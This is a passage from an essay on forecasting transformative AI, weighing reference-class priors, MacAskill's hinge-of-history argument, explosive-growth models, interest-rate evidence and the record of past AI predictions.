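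Someone who finds TAI too wild probably puts it in a different class, claims that the world is about to change completely. She has heard many of these, and they were nearly always wrong. Karnofsky considers a similar class, people who say that their own cause has enormous stakes, and agrees that most of them must be mistaken. He thinks the question is whether the claim about AI has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it than the other claims do.

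The two classes can give very different priors because we are comparing how often attempts to develop a technology succeed with how often announcements of upheaval come true. Announcing an upheaval takes little effort, so there are many such claims, and a prophecy with no mechanism behind it counts as much as a research programme with thousands of staff.

No one seems to have done the second count. Davidson suggests collecting predictions made between about 1850 and 1920 of technologies that sounded crazy at the time, and checking how many came true. The result would depend on which predictions the list included. Aeroplanes and atomic energy would presumably raise the success rate, while religious prophecies would lower it. Until someone does this, the claim that "such claims are almost always wrong" is only an impression.

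Other choices make AGI look closer. A different commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposed reasoning about the people interested in AI timing. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of them will become interested during the last doubling before it does, so anyone reading about the subject should expect AGI soon. But this assumes that AGI does arrive and that interest keeps growing until then. When alchemy was popular, people could have used the same argument to conclude that they would soon be able to turn lead into gold.

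AGI belongs to all of these classes, so logic doesn't single one out as correct. A class is more useful if its members resemble AGI in ways that affect whether a project succeeds, if there are enough of them to count, and if we can list them without first knowing how they turned out. These requirements conflict. The class of research programmes that might transform the world is highly relevant but has almost no members. Widening it to bold predictions in general adds a huge number of members, but the class then has little to do with AI.

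A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes could split her confidence between them. Suppose she thinks the record of technologies implies a 4% chance of AGI by some date, and the record of upheaval claims implies 0.1% (an invented figure). If she considers the two equally good guides, her prior is about 2%. Even if she is 90% sure that the record of upheaval claims is the better guide, her prior is about 0.5%, five times what that record implies alone. A very low prior therefore requires near-certainty about which class to use, which is hard to defend when the choice is so open.

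An enthusiast could use the same arithmetic by adding a class that gives 50%. This is a reason to check how each class relates to AI before giving it any weight, and it counts against the argument from interested observers at least as much as against the sceptic.

### What reviewers said about the model

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the work from four outside experts: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Karnofsky writes in *AI Timelines* that some reviews of his organisation's reports on AI contained significant disagreements, but that none seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or literature. He had an interest in the outcome, and there was hardly any consensus on these questions.

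Reviewers proposed other reference classes, which supports the view that Davidson's four have no special status. In a reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson also discusses at length the objection that AI research isn't a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1997, yet the model gives the first year the highest chance of success.

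He tested how much this matters by assuming that AGI requires several separate achievements. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25%, so that only the timing would change. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Needing several achievements makes early success very unlikely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades.

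The test assumes we have no idea how many of the achievements remain, but a sceptic may think she knows. If each remaining achievement follows Laplace's very optimistic rule, the chance of reaching them all by 2036 is 20% with one left, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. These figures treat the achievements as unrelated, which is too pessimistic, because a better learning method would probably help with several at once. Still, to get from Davidson's prior to a very low probability, the sceptic has to name particular obstacles and argue that they are both unsolved and separate, as some teams in the 2022 tournament tried to do.

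In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco checked whether Karnofsky's forecasts follow from the work he cites. They fitted curves to the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Ajeya Cotra's model of the computation needed for transformative AI, and Davidson's prior. The curves put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 between 8% and 25%, which fits Karnofsky's "more than 10%". For 2060 the range was 11% to 42%, below his 50%, but Simon and Vasco still found his forecast reasonable because he could give more weight to the survey and to Cotra's model.

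When they combined the sources, they gave more weight to those with narrower distributions, and Davidson's prior received only about 5% of the weight. This treats the prior as a third forecast competing with the other two, when it should be the starting point for both. Cotra's model and the survey draw on evidence about AI, so it would make more sense to ask whether that evidence is enough to justify moving from 13% to 50%.

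### Is the claim too vague for a probability?

Simon and Vasco also asked for a clearer definition of TAI. Karnofsky described it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", which is too vague to settle a bet. Some critics even say that a claim this vague can't be assigned a probability.

The usual comparison with the Industrial Revolution doesn't fully solve the problem. The world economy grew far more between 1940 and 2020 than in the 80 years after 1760, so one could argue that computer software has already caused a change that large. A growth threshold is easier to measure, but it can miss what people care about. AI might gradually take over most work and most decisions during 150 years of slow growth without any single year passing the threshold.

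The sources behind Karnofsky's estimate use different definitions too. Cotra's model is about AI that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable, while the survey and Davidson ask about machines that match or beat people at nearly every task. Simon and Vasco thought systems meeting the survey's or Davidson's definition could also automate research. Karnofsky says his sources should therefore slightly underestimate the chance of what he has in mind, but he doesn't say by how much.

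A forecast can't be scored if its terms are loosely defined, but a forecaster can still make one by listing the more exact claims that "transformative AI" might mean and giving a probability for each. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' odds for 2070 differed by a factor of almost four between AGI and 15% growth. That is a large difference, but small compared with the differences between reference classes. Vagueness also doesn't justify a low probability, since a loosely worded claim is usually easier to satisfy than a strict one.

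The objection is more serious for anyone who wants a precise prior. Davidson admits that his method may not respond to small changes in the definition of AGI, because he chooses *p* by rough judgement about broad classes. Yet in the 2018 conference survey, raising the threshold from 90% of paid tasks to 99% doubled the expected wait. A method that doesn't distinguish between those two milestones may show that one in a million is too low a starting probability, but it isn't precise enough for choosing between 3% and 8%.

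## The argument that no century is likely to be the decisive one

Davidson's prior comes from counting years of AI research, but a sceptic can count centuries instead. Human history, past and future, may contain millions of centuries, and only one can be the most important. People who expect TAI soon often say that this century is the most important.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) sets out the case against the claim that our century is the decisive one. The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed that the next few centuries would be the most important ever. MacAskill describes two views on which our time might be the hinge. On one, humanity has recently become able to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned how to prevent that. On the other, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist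 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the first superintelligent AI will permanently impose on civilisation either its own values or those of the people who control it.

### MacAskill's argument, step by step

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. He has a practical question in mind, which is whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or invest it. At 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so spending it now makes sense only if today's opportunities are unusually good. The claim he tests is that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. He argues against it like this:

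1. If humanity survives and spreads to other stars, a vast number of people will live after us.
2. Before looking at anything particular about our own time, we should reason as if we had been picked at random from everyone who ever lives.
3. The prior probability that we are among the most influential is therefore tiny.
4. The evidence that we are consists of informal arguments, on a subject where people reason unreliably.
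5. It is therefore more likely that we have made a mistake than that we live at the hinge.

If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million, and raising it to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. For comparison, MacAskill says a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3.

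He gives two reasons why people may overrate their own time. Current events are vivid, while we take past ones for granted and can't picture future ones. People who want more done about extinction risk also have a motive, perhaps unconscious, to overstate the case. In ancient China, the Qin statesman Li Si made the same mistake when he urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

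MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't depend on the prior. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, accepted slavery and had no idea how long humanity might last, so she would have done more good by leaving her money to us than by spending it herself. If knowledge keeps growing, our descendants will likewise be better placed than we are to do good with our money.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill's method also counts against his own claim that we are more influential than anyone before us. About 100 billion people have lived, so by that method the prior for being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill evidently thinks a comparison with 1600 is enough to overcome that prior. He can reply that we know a lot about 1600 and nothing about the year 3000, but then the quality of the evidence matters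 more than the size of the prior.

### Does every century deserve an equal chance?

The tiny prior depends on assuming that the long future will happen. Mogensen objects that Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last. If they are, each of them has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. That alone makes the prior at least 0.10 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

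MacAskill answered a similar objection in a January 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded. He said he wanted to focus on futures in which humanity lasts a very long time, because those matter most to someone deciding how to do good. This is a fair answer to the question of how to do good, but it means that his prior is not an estimate of how likely this century is to be dangerous. He admitted that he wasn't comfortable with how the prior dealt with extinction.

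Toby Ord, whose table of existential risks helped inspire the 2022 tournament, objected to giving all centuries an equal chance. In MacAskill's account of the exchange, Ord treats the decisive century as an event that could happen at any time and hasn't happened yet. He then uses the Jeffreys prior, a relative of Laplace's rule. Laplace in effect imagines one success and one failure before the count begins, while the Jeffreys prior imagines half of each. After *n* centuries without the event:

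*chance that it happens in the next century = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)*

With 1,000 centuries behind us, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. Counting people instead of centuries gives about 5%, because such a large share of everyone who has ever lived is alive now. For large numbers, the formula becomes:

*chance = 1 − √(past people ÷ (past people + people this century))*

If this century adds a tenth to the number of people who lived before it, the result is 4.7%. Neither formula includes the length of the future, so a longer future doesn't lower the prior.

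MacAskill replies that the answer depends too much on where the count begins. Starting with the first life on Earth instead of the first humans would change it greatly, yet both seem reasonable. He also says that anyone using this prior would have expected the decisive time to be in the past, and the arithmetic supports him. At the dawn of humanity, the Jeffreys prior would have given a 98% chance that the event would happen within the first 1,000 centuries. Davidson rejected Laplace's rule for AI research because it was overconfident early on in the same way, so Ord's 5% is not secure.

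The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out a better reason to favour early centuries. Once humanity has died out or someone has fixed its values permanently, no later century can be decisive. A million centuries from now, everything important will probably have been settled already. Early populations are also small compared with those of a civilisation spread across the stars, so each person in them has a larger share of the total influence.

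MacAskill accepts considerations like these, but treats them as evidence that should move us away from the prior. Whether we call them evidence or part of the prior makes little difference. He said in the interview that it hardly matters whether we start at one in a million or one in a trillion, because a longer future also makes our position near its beginning more remarkable, so the update is correspondingly larger. After accounting for the unusual features of our time, he put the chance that it is the most influential at between 0.1% and 1%.

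### What we already know about this century

Karnofsky starts from a similar position, defending a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century. He estimates at least a one-in-three chance that AI will end humanity's time as the main force in world events, and at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy, lasting billions of years. Multiplying the two gives about one in six.

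Karnofsky first works out the sceptic's prior. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on the definition. If our future is as long as our past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, so the prior is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million.

He then argues that we already know this is not an average century. People began building civilisations only about 10,000 years ago, and they already have computers and spacecraft. He thinks it is reasonable to expect our descendants to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give them a 10% chance of doing so within the next 100. Either way, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch.

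MacAskill's chapter includes another way to derive this number. He argues that economic growth near today's rate can't last 10,000 years. So anyone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around us. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives each century 0.1%.

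The table shows the Bayes factor needed to reach Karnofsky's range from each of these starting points:

| Starting point | Probability | Factor to reach 15% | Factor to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances over billions of years | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| Karnofsky's lower prior | 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| Karnofsky's adjusted prior | 1 in 1,000 | 176 | 428 |
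| Top of MacAskill's range | 1 in 100 | 17 | 42 |
| Ord's prior, counting people | 1 in 20 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

The definitions differ somewhat, since MacAskill is concerned with how much good people can do and Karnofsky with how much is at stake. But their positions are much closer than their conclusions suggest. Someone who accepts the basic facts about our place in history does not need evidence with a factor in the millions. Karnofsky admits that he still has a burden of proof, and it is a heavy one, requiring a factor of roughly 180 to 430.

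### When ordinary evidence is enough

A tiny prior need not be a serious obstacle. In Condorcet's lottery, one man's report that a particular ticket had won was enough to overcome odds of 99,999 to 1 against that ticket, because he would hardly ever name it by mistake.

MacAskill anticipates this reply and answers it with the example of a pack of cards. If someone shuffles the pack and deals it face up, the resulting order had a prior of about 1 in 10^68, yet a glance justifies believing that the cards are in that order. If they come out in perfect order, suit by suit, we should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce this order as any other, but an unshuffled pack would often look like this. He thinks the belief that we live at the hinge is "fishy" in the same way, because flawed reasoning would often produce it.

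Suppose a historian who is right nine times in ten tries to pick the decisive century out of 1,000, and picks her own. If her mistakes fall evenly on all the wrong centuries, the Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.1/999, or about 9,000, and the probability that her century is decisive rises from 0.1% to 90%. If she is equally reliable but half her mistakes consist of picking her own century, the factor is 0.9 divided by 0.05, or 18, and the probability rises to only 1.8%.

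This limits what a single argument can achieve. If people reasoning in a certain way would wrongly pick their own century more than once in 176 tries, their conclusion can't supply the factor needed to reach 15%. For 30%, the limit is once in 428. Nobody has measured this error rate, but one in 176 would be very low for informal reasoning about the distant future. Several pieces of evidence together could do better, but only if the same bias doesn't affect all of them.

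Karnofsky distrusts any way of thinking that would reliably lead people living in the most important century to deny it. MacAskill's argument doesn't quite do that. He told 80,000 Hours that a president who learned that AGI had been built and was awaiting instructions would have extremely strong evidence of living at a decisive time. In 2020 he complained that nobody had evidence like that. People living in the most important century could therefore recognise it, though perhaps only when it was too late to prepare.

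### Transformation without a decisive century

Even if MacAskill is right that this century is unlikely to be the most influential one, TAI could still arrive in it, because more than one century can contain a transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution. Farming and industry are two such changes in roughly 10,000 years, which suggests a prior of about 2% per century. Moving from that prior to Karnofsky's two-thirds for TAI this century means multiplying the odds by 98, compared with about 2,000 from a prior of 1 in 1,000. Davidson's prior, based on the effort put into AI, is 20% by 2100, which requires a factor of only 8.

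MacAskill's definition of influence separates the two claims further. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, imagined a random number generator settling humanity's future. The century in which that happened would be important, but not influential in MacAskill's sense, because nobody could change the result. TAI might likewise arrive when people don't know how to steer it, or after earlier generations had better chances to do so. An engineered plague or a world war could also make a century the most influential without any TAI.

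The claims are still connected:

*P(most influential century) ≥ P(TAI this century) × P(most influential century, given TAI)*

Suppose a forecaster gives the hinge claim a 1% chance. If she thinks TAI would have a 20% chance of making its century the most influential, she can't give TAI more than a 5% chance of arriving this century. If she lowers the 20% to 2% because she thinks many later changes will matter as much, that limit rises to 50%. MacAskill says that people who can't believe we are at the hinge must reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. They can do so by doubting that AI will permanently determine the future, while still expecting TAI soon.

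In 2020, MacAskill put the chance of a shift to much faster economic growth in the next century at something like 10%, at least ten times his estimate of the chance that this century is the decisive one. He also stressed that he was not arguing that existential risk is low. Our century can be dangerous without being the decisive one if the risk rises and stays high for thousands of years.

### How MacAskill's view changed

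MacAskill moved a little towards the hinge claim later in 2020. In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, he said that his position hadn't changed much, but that he had become more open to growth of 5% or 10% a year or more during the coming century. Faster growth means inventing more technologies in less time, which raises the chance of reaching one that decides the future. He considered this the best argument that our time is unusually influential.

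By 2025 William MacAskill believed that humanity was entering one of its most critical periods. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him again that March, it titled one section "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history". The same month, he and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many decisions that would be hard to reverse.

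This is a large change for someone who in 2020 thought AI was unlikely to arrive soon. But "one of the most critical periods" is a weaker claim than the one he had argued against, and someone can accept it while leaving open that a later century will matter more.

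## The argument from steady economic growth

Many economists doubt that economic growth will speed up, the prospect that swayed MacAskill in 2020. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The world economy, which also gains from rising population and from poorer countries catching up, has grown by about 3%. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived during that time without permanently raising the rate.

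At 3% a year, an economy doubles in about 23 years. At 15% it doubles in five years, and at 30% in less than three. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines "explosive growth" as more than 30% a year. China never sustained more than 10%, even though it could copy technology that richer countries had already developed.

The sceptic can accept that AI is useful. Perhaps the economy needed electricity and then computers just to keep growing at 2%, and AI is the next invention in the series. AI could then matter as much as electricity did without changing the growth rate.

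### Thorstad on diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that claims of very fast growth carry a heavy burden of proof. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) argues against the idea that self-improving AI will become many times more intelligent than people at an accelerating rate. He separates this idea from claims about the economy, which he calls contentious but worth taking seriously. His reasons are still relevant to explosive economic growth, because the case for it also relies on AI speeding up research.

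Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if its prior probability is low. He says that advocates of such a claim need many excellent reasons for it, and that showing very fast growth is physically possible isn't enough. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 18 months. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow that much.

He gives four reasons to expect AI progress to slow down:

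- Good ideas get harder to find, as fish do once someone has caught the easy ones. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their chips from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing their research effort, because each unit of effort came to achieve one-eighteenth as much.
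- A single bottleneck can hold everything up. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way. Circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across.
- More computing power buys less and less intelligence. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

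Thorstad's last reason is the weakest. He cites chess programs, whose ratings rose only linearly as their computing power grew exponentially. But ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. He also invites advocates to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which has been doubling every few months, is now a reasonable candidate, although developers have also been spending much more on computation.

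Thorstad gives no number for the prior. He also lists the extraordinary nature of the claim as a fifth reason for doubt, which risks counting the same thing twice. If the prior is low because rapid growth usually runs into diminishing returns, diminishing returns can't lower it again. TAI also requires much less than the claim he attacks. Machines that could do most human work as well as people do would be enough, even if they weren't hundreds of times more intelligent than anyone.

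### Ten thousand years of data

The growth rate looks much less steady over a longer period. According to Davidson, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred more to reach 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. He rejects the objection that 30% is too far outside past experience, because the same objection would have wrongly ruled out the growth rates of 1400 and 1900.

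The argument from steady growth would also have been right in nearly every other century. Counting the two tenfold rises gives a base rate of about 2% per century, the same as counting farming and industry did. That is close to the 2.75% chance that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave to a year of 15% growth by 2100. Using a higher figure means relying on the second rise having come much faster than the first.

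To measure this acceleration, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The model allows growth to speed up as the economy gets bigger and includes random shocks. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, again gives 2047.

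Infinite output is impossible. Roodman takes the model's prediction of it as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could boom or collapse, and that something the model leaves out will eventually matter. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate instead peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

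The ancient figures are also partly guesswork. Roodman's estimate for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each, and his next data point is 5,000 years later. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so for most of the series "output" is little more than an estimate of population.

Davidson accepts that growth may not have accelerated between 5000 BC and 1500. His own check suggested that it had, but a longer analysis by the researcher Ben Garfinkel reached a different conclusion. If Garfinkel is right, history may contain only one large jump in growth, around the Industrial Revolution. One jump is still a precedent, but nobody can use it to predict when the next will come.

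Some independent evidence supports steady acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC, including Australia, Tasmania and the Americas. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more people should have had better technology by 1500. The rankings by initial population and by technology matched perfectly, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the more populous regions also had more land and more species to domesticate, so population may not be the whole explanation.

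Roodman tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given year and then predicting that year's output. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, while the four most recent results, since 1990, were low relative to its predictions. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth, which is a reason to doubt its forecast for the next few decades.

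### The feedback loop and what decides it

Roodman explains the acceleration with the example of an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output to two units, as building a second copy of the economy would. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four units, because any number of people can use the same idea.

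The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

This feedback loop works only if the number of workers grows with output. For most of history it did, because more food meant more people. Around 1880, people in richer countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, which broke the loop. As *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points out, the most plausible models of growth can therefore explain both the earlier acceleration and the steady growth since.

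AI could restart the loop if output could buy machines that do the work of people. How well they replace people is measured by the elasticity of substitution. A simple model shows why it matters:

*output = technology × (½ × machines^r + ½ × workers^r)^(1/r)*

*elasticity of substitution = 1 ÷ (1 − r)*

The table shows output with one worker and one unit of technology. When the elasticity is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of machines × workers.

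| Machines | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, adding machines can at most double output, because some of the work still needs a person. At 1, output keeps rising, but each new machine adds so little that machines alone can't sustain growth. At 2, output per machine never falls below a quarter of a unit. An economy that reinvests a fifth of its output can then increase its stock of machines by at least 5% a year without adding workers, ignoring wear and tear. Doubling the level of technology raises that minimum to 10%, and a sixfold improvement raises it to 30%. If the machines can also do research, technology keeps improving and growth keeps accelerating.

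Davidson found that in many growth models, the deciding condition is whether this elasticity rises above 1. Thorstad acknowledges that these models already assume ideas get harder to find. Research can still speed up because the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, since an elasticity below 1 is a bottleneck. A single essential task that isn't automated can hold back the whole economy. Regulation, slow physical experiments and shortages of materials might have the same effect. Davidson replies that people would have huge incentives to remove such obstacles or reorganise work around them, and that only one country would need to succeed. He thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

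He gave a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century, and a better than one-in-three chance that it would then do so. Multiplying the two gives a probability of at least 10%, and he estimates about 30% in an appendix to his report. Starting from a base rate of 2%, reaching 10% requires a Bayes factor of about 5, and reaching 30% requires 21. The growth models can provide part of that evidence, but economists have had little chance to test them in a world where machines can replace workers.

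### What economists expect

An earlier survey of experts on long-run growth implied a probability of explosive growth well below 1%. Davidson gave this result little weight because the survey had shown the experts only twentieth-century data and had not mentioned AI. He suggested that they might have given higher probabilities if it had.

The survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about AI. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

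Respondents also made forecasts for a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, matches their current cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. This is close to the condition under which Davidson put the chance of explosive growth at better than one in three. The economists' median forecast was growth of 3.5% by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. These would be large changes, but growth was about as fast after the Second World War.

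The economists gave this scenario only about a 14% chance, but convincing a typical economist that it was certain would raise their growth forecast by only about one percentage point. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the economy in 2050 comes more from differing views on the effects of highly capable AI than from differing views on how fast AI will progress.

Mentioning AI did not persuade the typical economist of Davidson's view. Respondents defended their overall forecasts by citing past growth, slow adoption, an ageing population, regulation and infrastructure shortages. Slow adoption is a weaker objection in the rapid scenario, because the technology arrives 20 years before 2050. Medians also don't show the minority who expect much faster growth, and forecasts varied more widely in this scenario. We can't tell from the medians how many economists had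 considered the feedback loop and rejected it.

Published estimates differ even more because they rest on different assumptions about what AI can do. Daron Acemoglu expects realistic near-term adoption to add only 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries well placed to use it. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity growth could exceed 18% a year. Acemoglu and Korinek could both be right, since Acemoglu is describing tools like today's rather than the machines in Korinek's model, which replace workers.

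### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer another forecast, and Carlsmith gave their expectations as a reason for scepticism. In 2023 the economist Basil Halperin, who later worked on the survey with Karger, argued with two colleagues that low interest rates are evidence against imminent TAI. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. If investors expected either, they would lend only at high rates. In a standard model of saving:

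*real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (dislike of uneven spending × expected growth)*

The real rate is the interest rate minus inflation. If impatience is 1%, the dislike of uneven spending is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, 2% growth implies a real rate of 3% and 30% growth implies 31%. Real yields on long-term US government bonds were below 2% when Halperin and his colleagues wrote.

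Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't think TAI is likely within a decade, but they are compatible with investors seeing a 10% chance over 30 years. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI will either kill them or make them so rich that another dollar hardly matters. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would be nearly worthless to them in either case, so they would pay about 10% less for it. That would raise its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy. A 50% chance within ten years would add about seven percentage points to the yield on a ten-year bond, which would be obvious.

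Investors could also be wrong. Markets usually correct mistakes because someone can profit from them, but a trader who bets on TAI may collect only when the money is no longer much use to her. She could profit earlier if other investors came to agree with her, but that could take many years.

The theory also may not fit a world with TAI. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more in order to own some of the machines, which would push interest rates down. If most of the gains went to a few owners, the typical saver would have no reason to expect to get rich.

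Interest rates also reflect beliefs about both AI and its economic effects. Investors who think like the economists in the survey could expect very capable AI by 2030 and still price bonds for 3.5% growth. Low rates would then be evidence that investors doubt AI will transform the economy, but not that they expect AGI to come late.

### The economy so far

Davidson expected explosive growth to show up in one sector before it affected national totals, just as manufacturing grew rapidly before the Industrial Revolution noticeably raised overall growth. In 2021 he saw no sector that was both growing by anything like 30% a year and clearly able to become most of the economy. The economist William Nordhaus tested US data up to 2014 for seven signs of approaching explosive growth. Five were absent, and the other two were changing too slowly for explosive growth to arrive before about 2100.

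AI companies now pass the first half of Davidson's test, since their revenue grew far faster than 30% in 2025. But he warned that many small industries grow quickly for a while without affecting the wider economy, and AI revenue was still a tiny share of world output at the end of 2025.

The evidence from jobs is mixed. In one of the studies that Karger and colleagues review, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19%. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Other American studies found that the overall mix of occupations had hardly changed and that wages in the most exposed sectors had not fallen.

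Karger and colleagues conclude that any effect of AI on the whole economy is still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise productivity by only 0.7% over a decade, which would be almost impossible to detect. The top of the OECD's range is a gain of nearly 14%, which should be visible after several years. Someone who expects explosive growth only after machines can replace most workers would not expect to see it in national statistics yet, so the absence of such growth is weak evidence against that view.

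Growth figures might give no warning of catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting growth of 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Other predictions are easier to test. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, while the median respondent in the 2026 survey expected only a small fall in the share of people in the workforce, about what ageing alone would cause.

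## Past AI hype, high stakes and the standard of evidence

Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and many people with a stake in the field made confident predictions before him. Sceptics often discount forecasts of transformative AI for this reason. They point out that enthusiasts have long said thinking machines were about 20 years away and the machines didn't arrive, and they conclude that today's forecasts are probably wrong too.

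### What people predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) checked this history for Open Philanthropy by reading accounts of the field and tracing famous predictions to their original sources. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973.

Some early AI predictions were as bold as people remember. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and causing an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his forecast had moved from 16 years away to 24.

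Other famous predictions are less reliable evidence of past hype. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one clear error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also partly defends Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Simon added that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, so Simon may have meant the claim literally.

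Researchers as a group were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. More than half therefore expected it by a date that has now passed, but only the 27% made the kind of prediction that sceptics usually cite.

The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly in expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. As companies bought them, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Senior researchers were already warning in 1984 that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". This episode is a good reason to be careful about investment booms, but few people at the time were predicting human-level AI, so it hardly counts as a second failure of that forecast.

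### Always 20 years away?

The best-known evidence of a pattern in AI predictions comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They collected 95 predictions and found that the most common one was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

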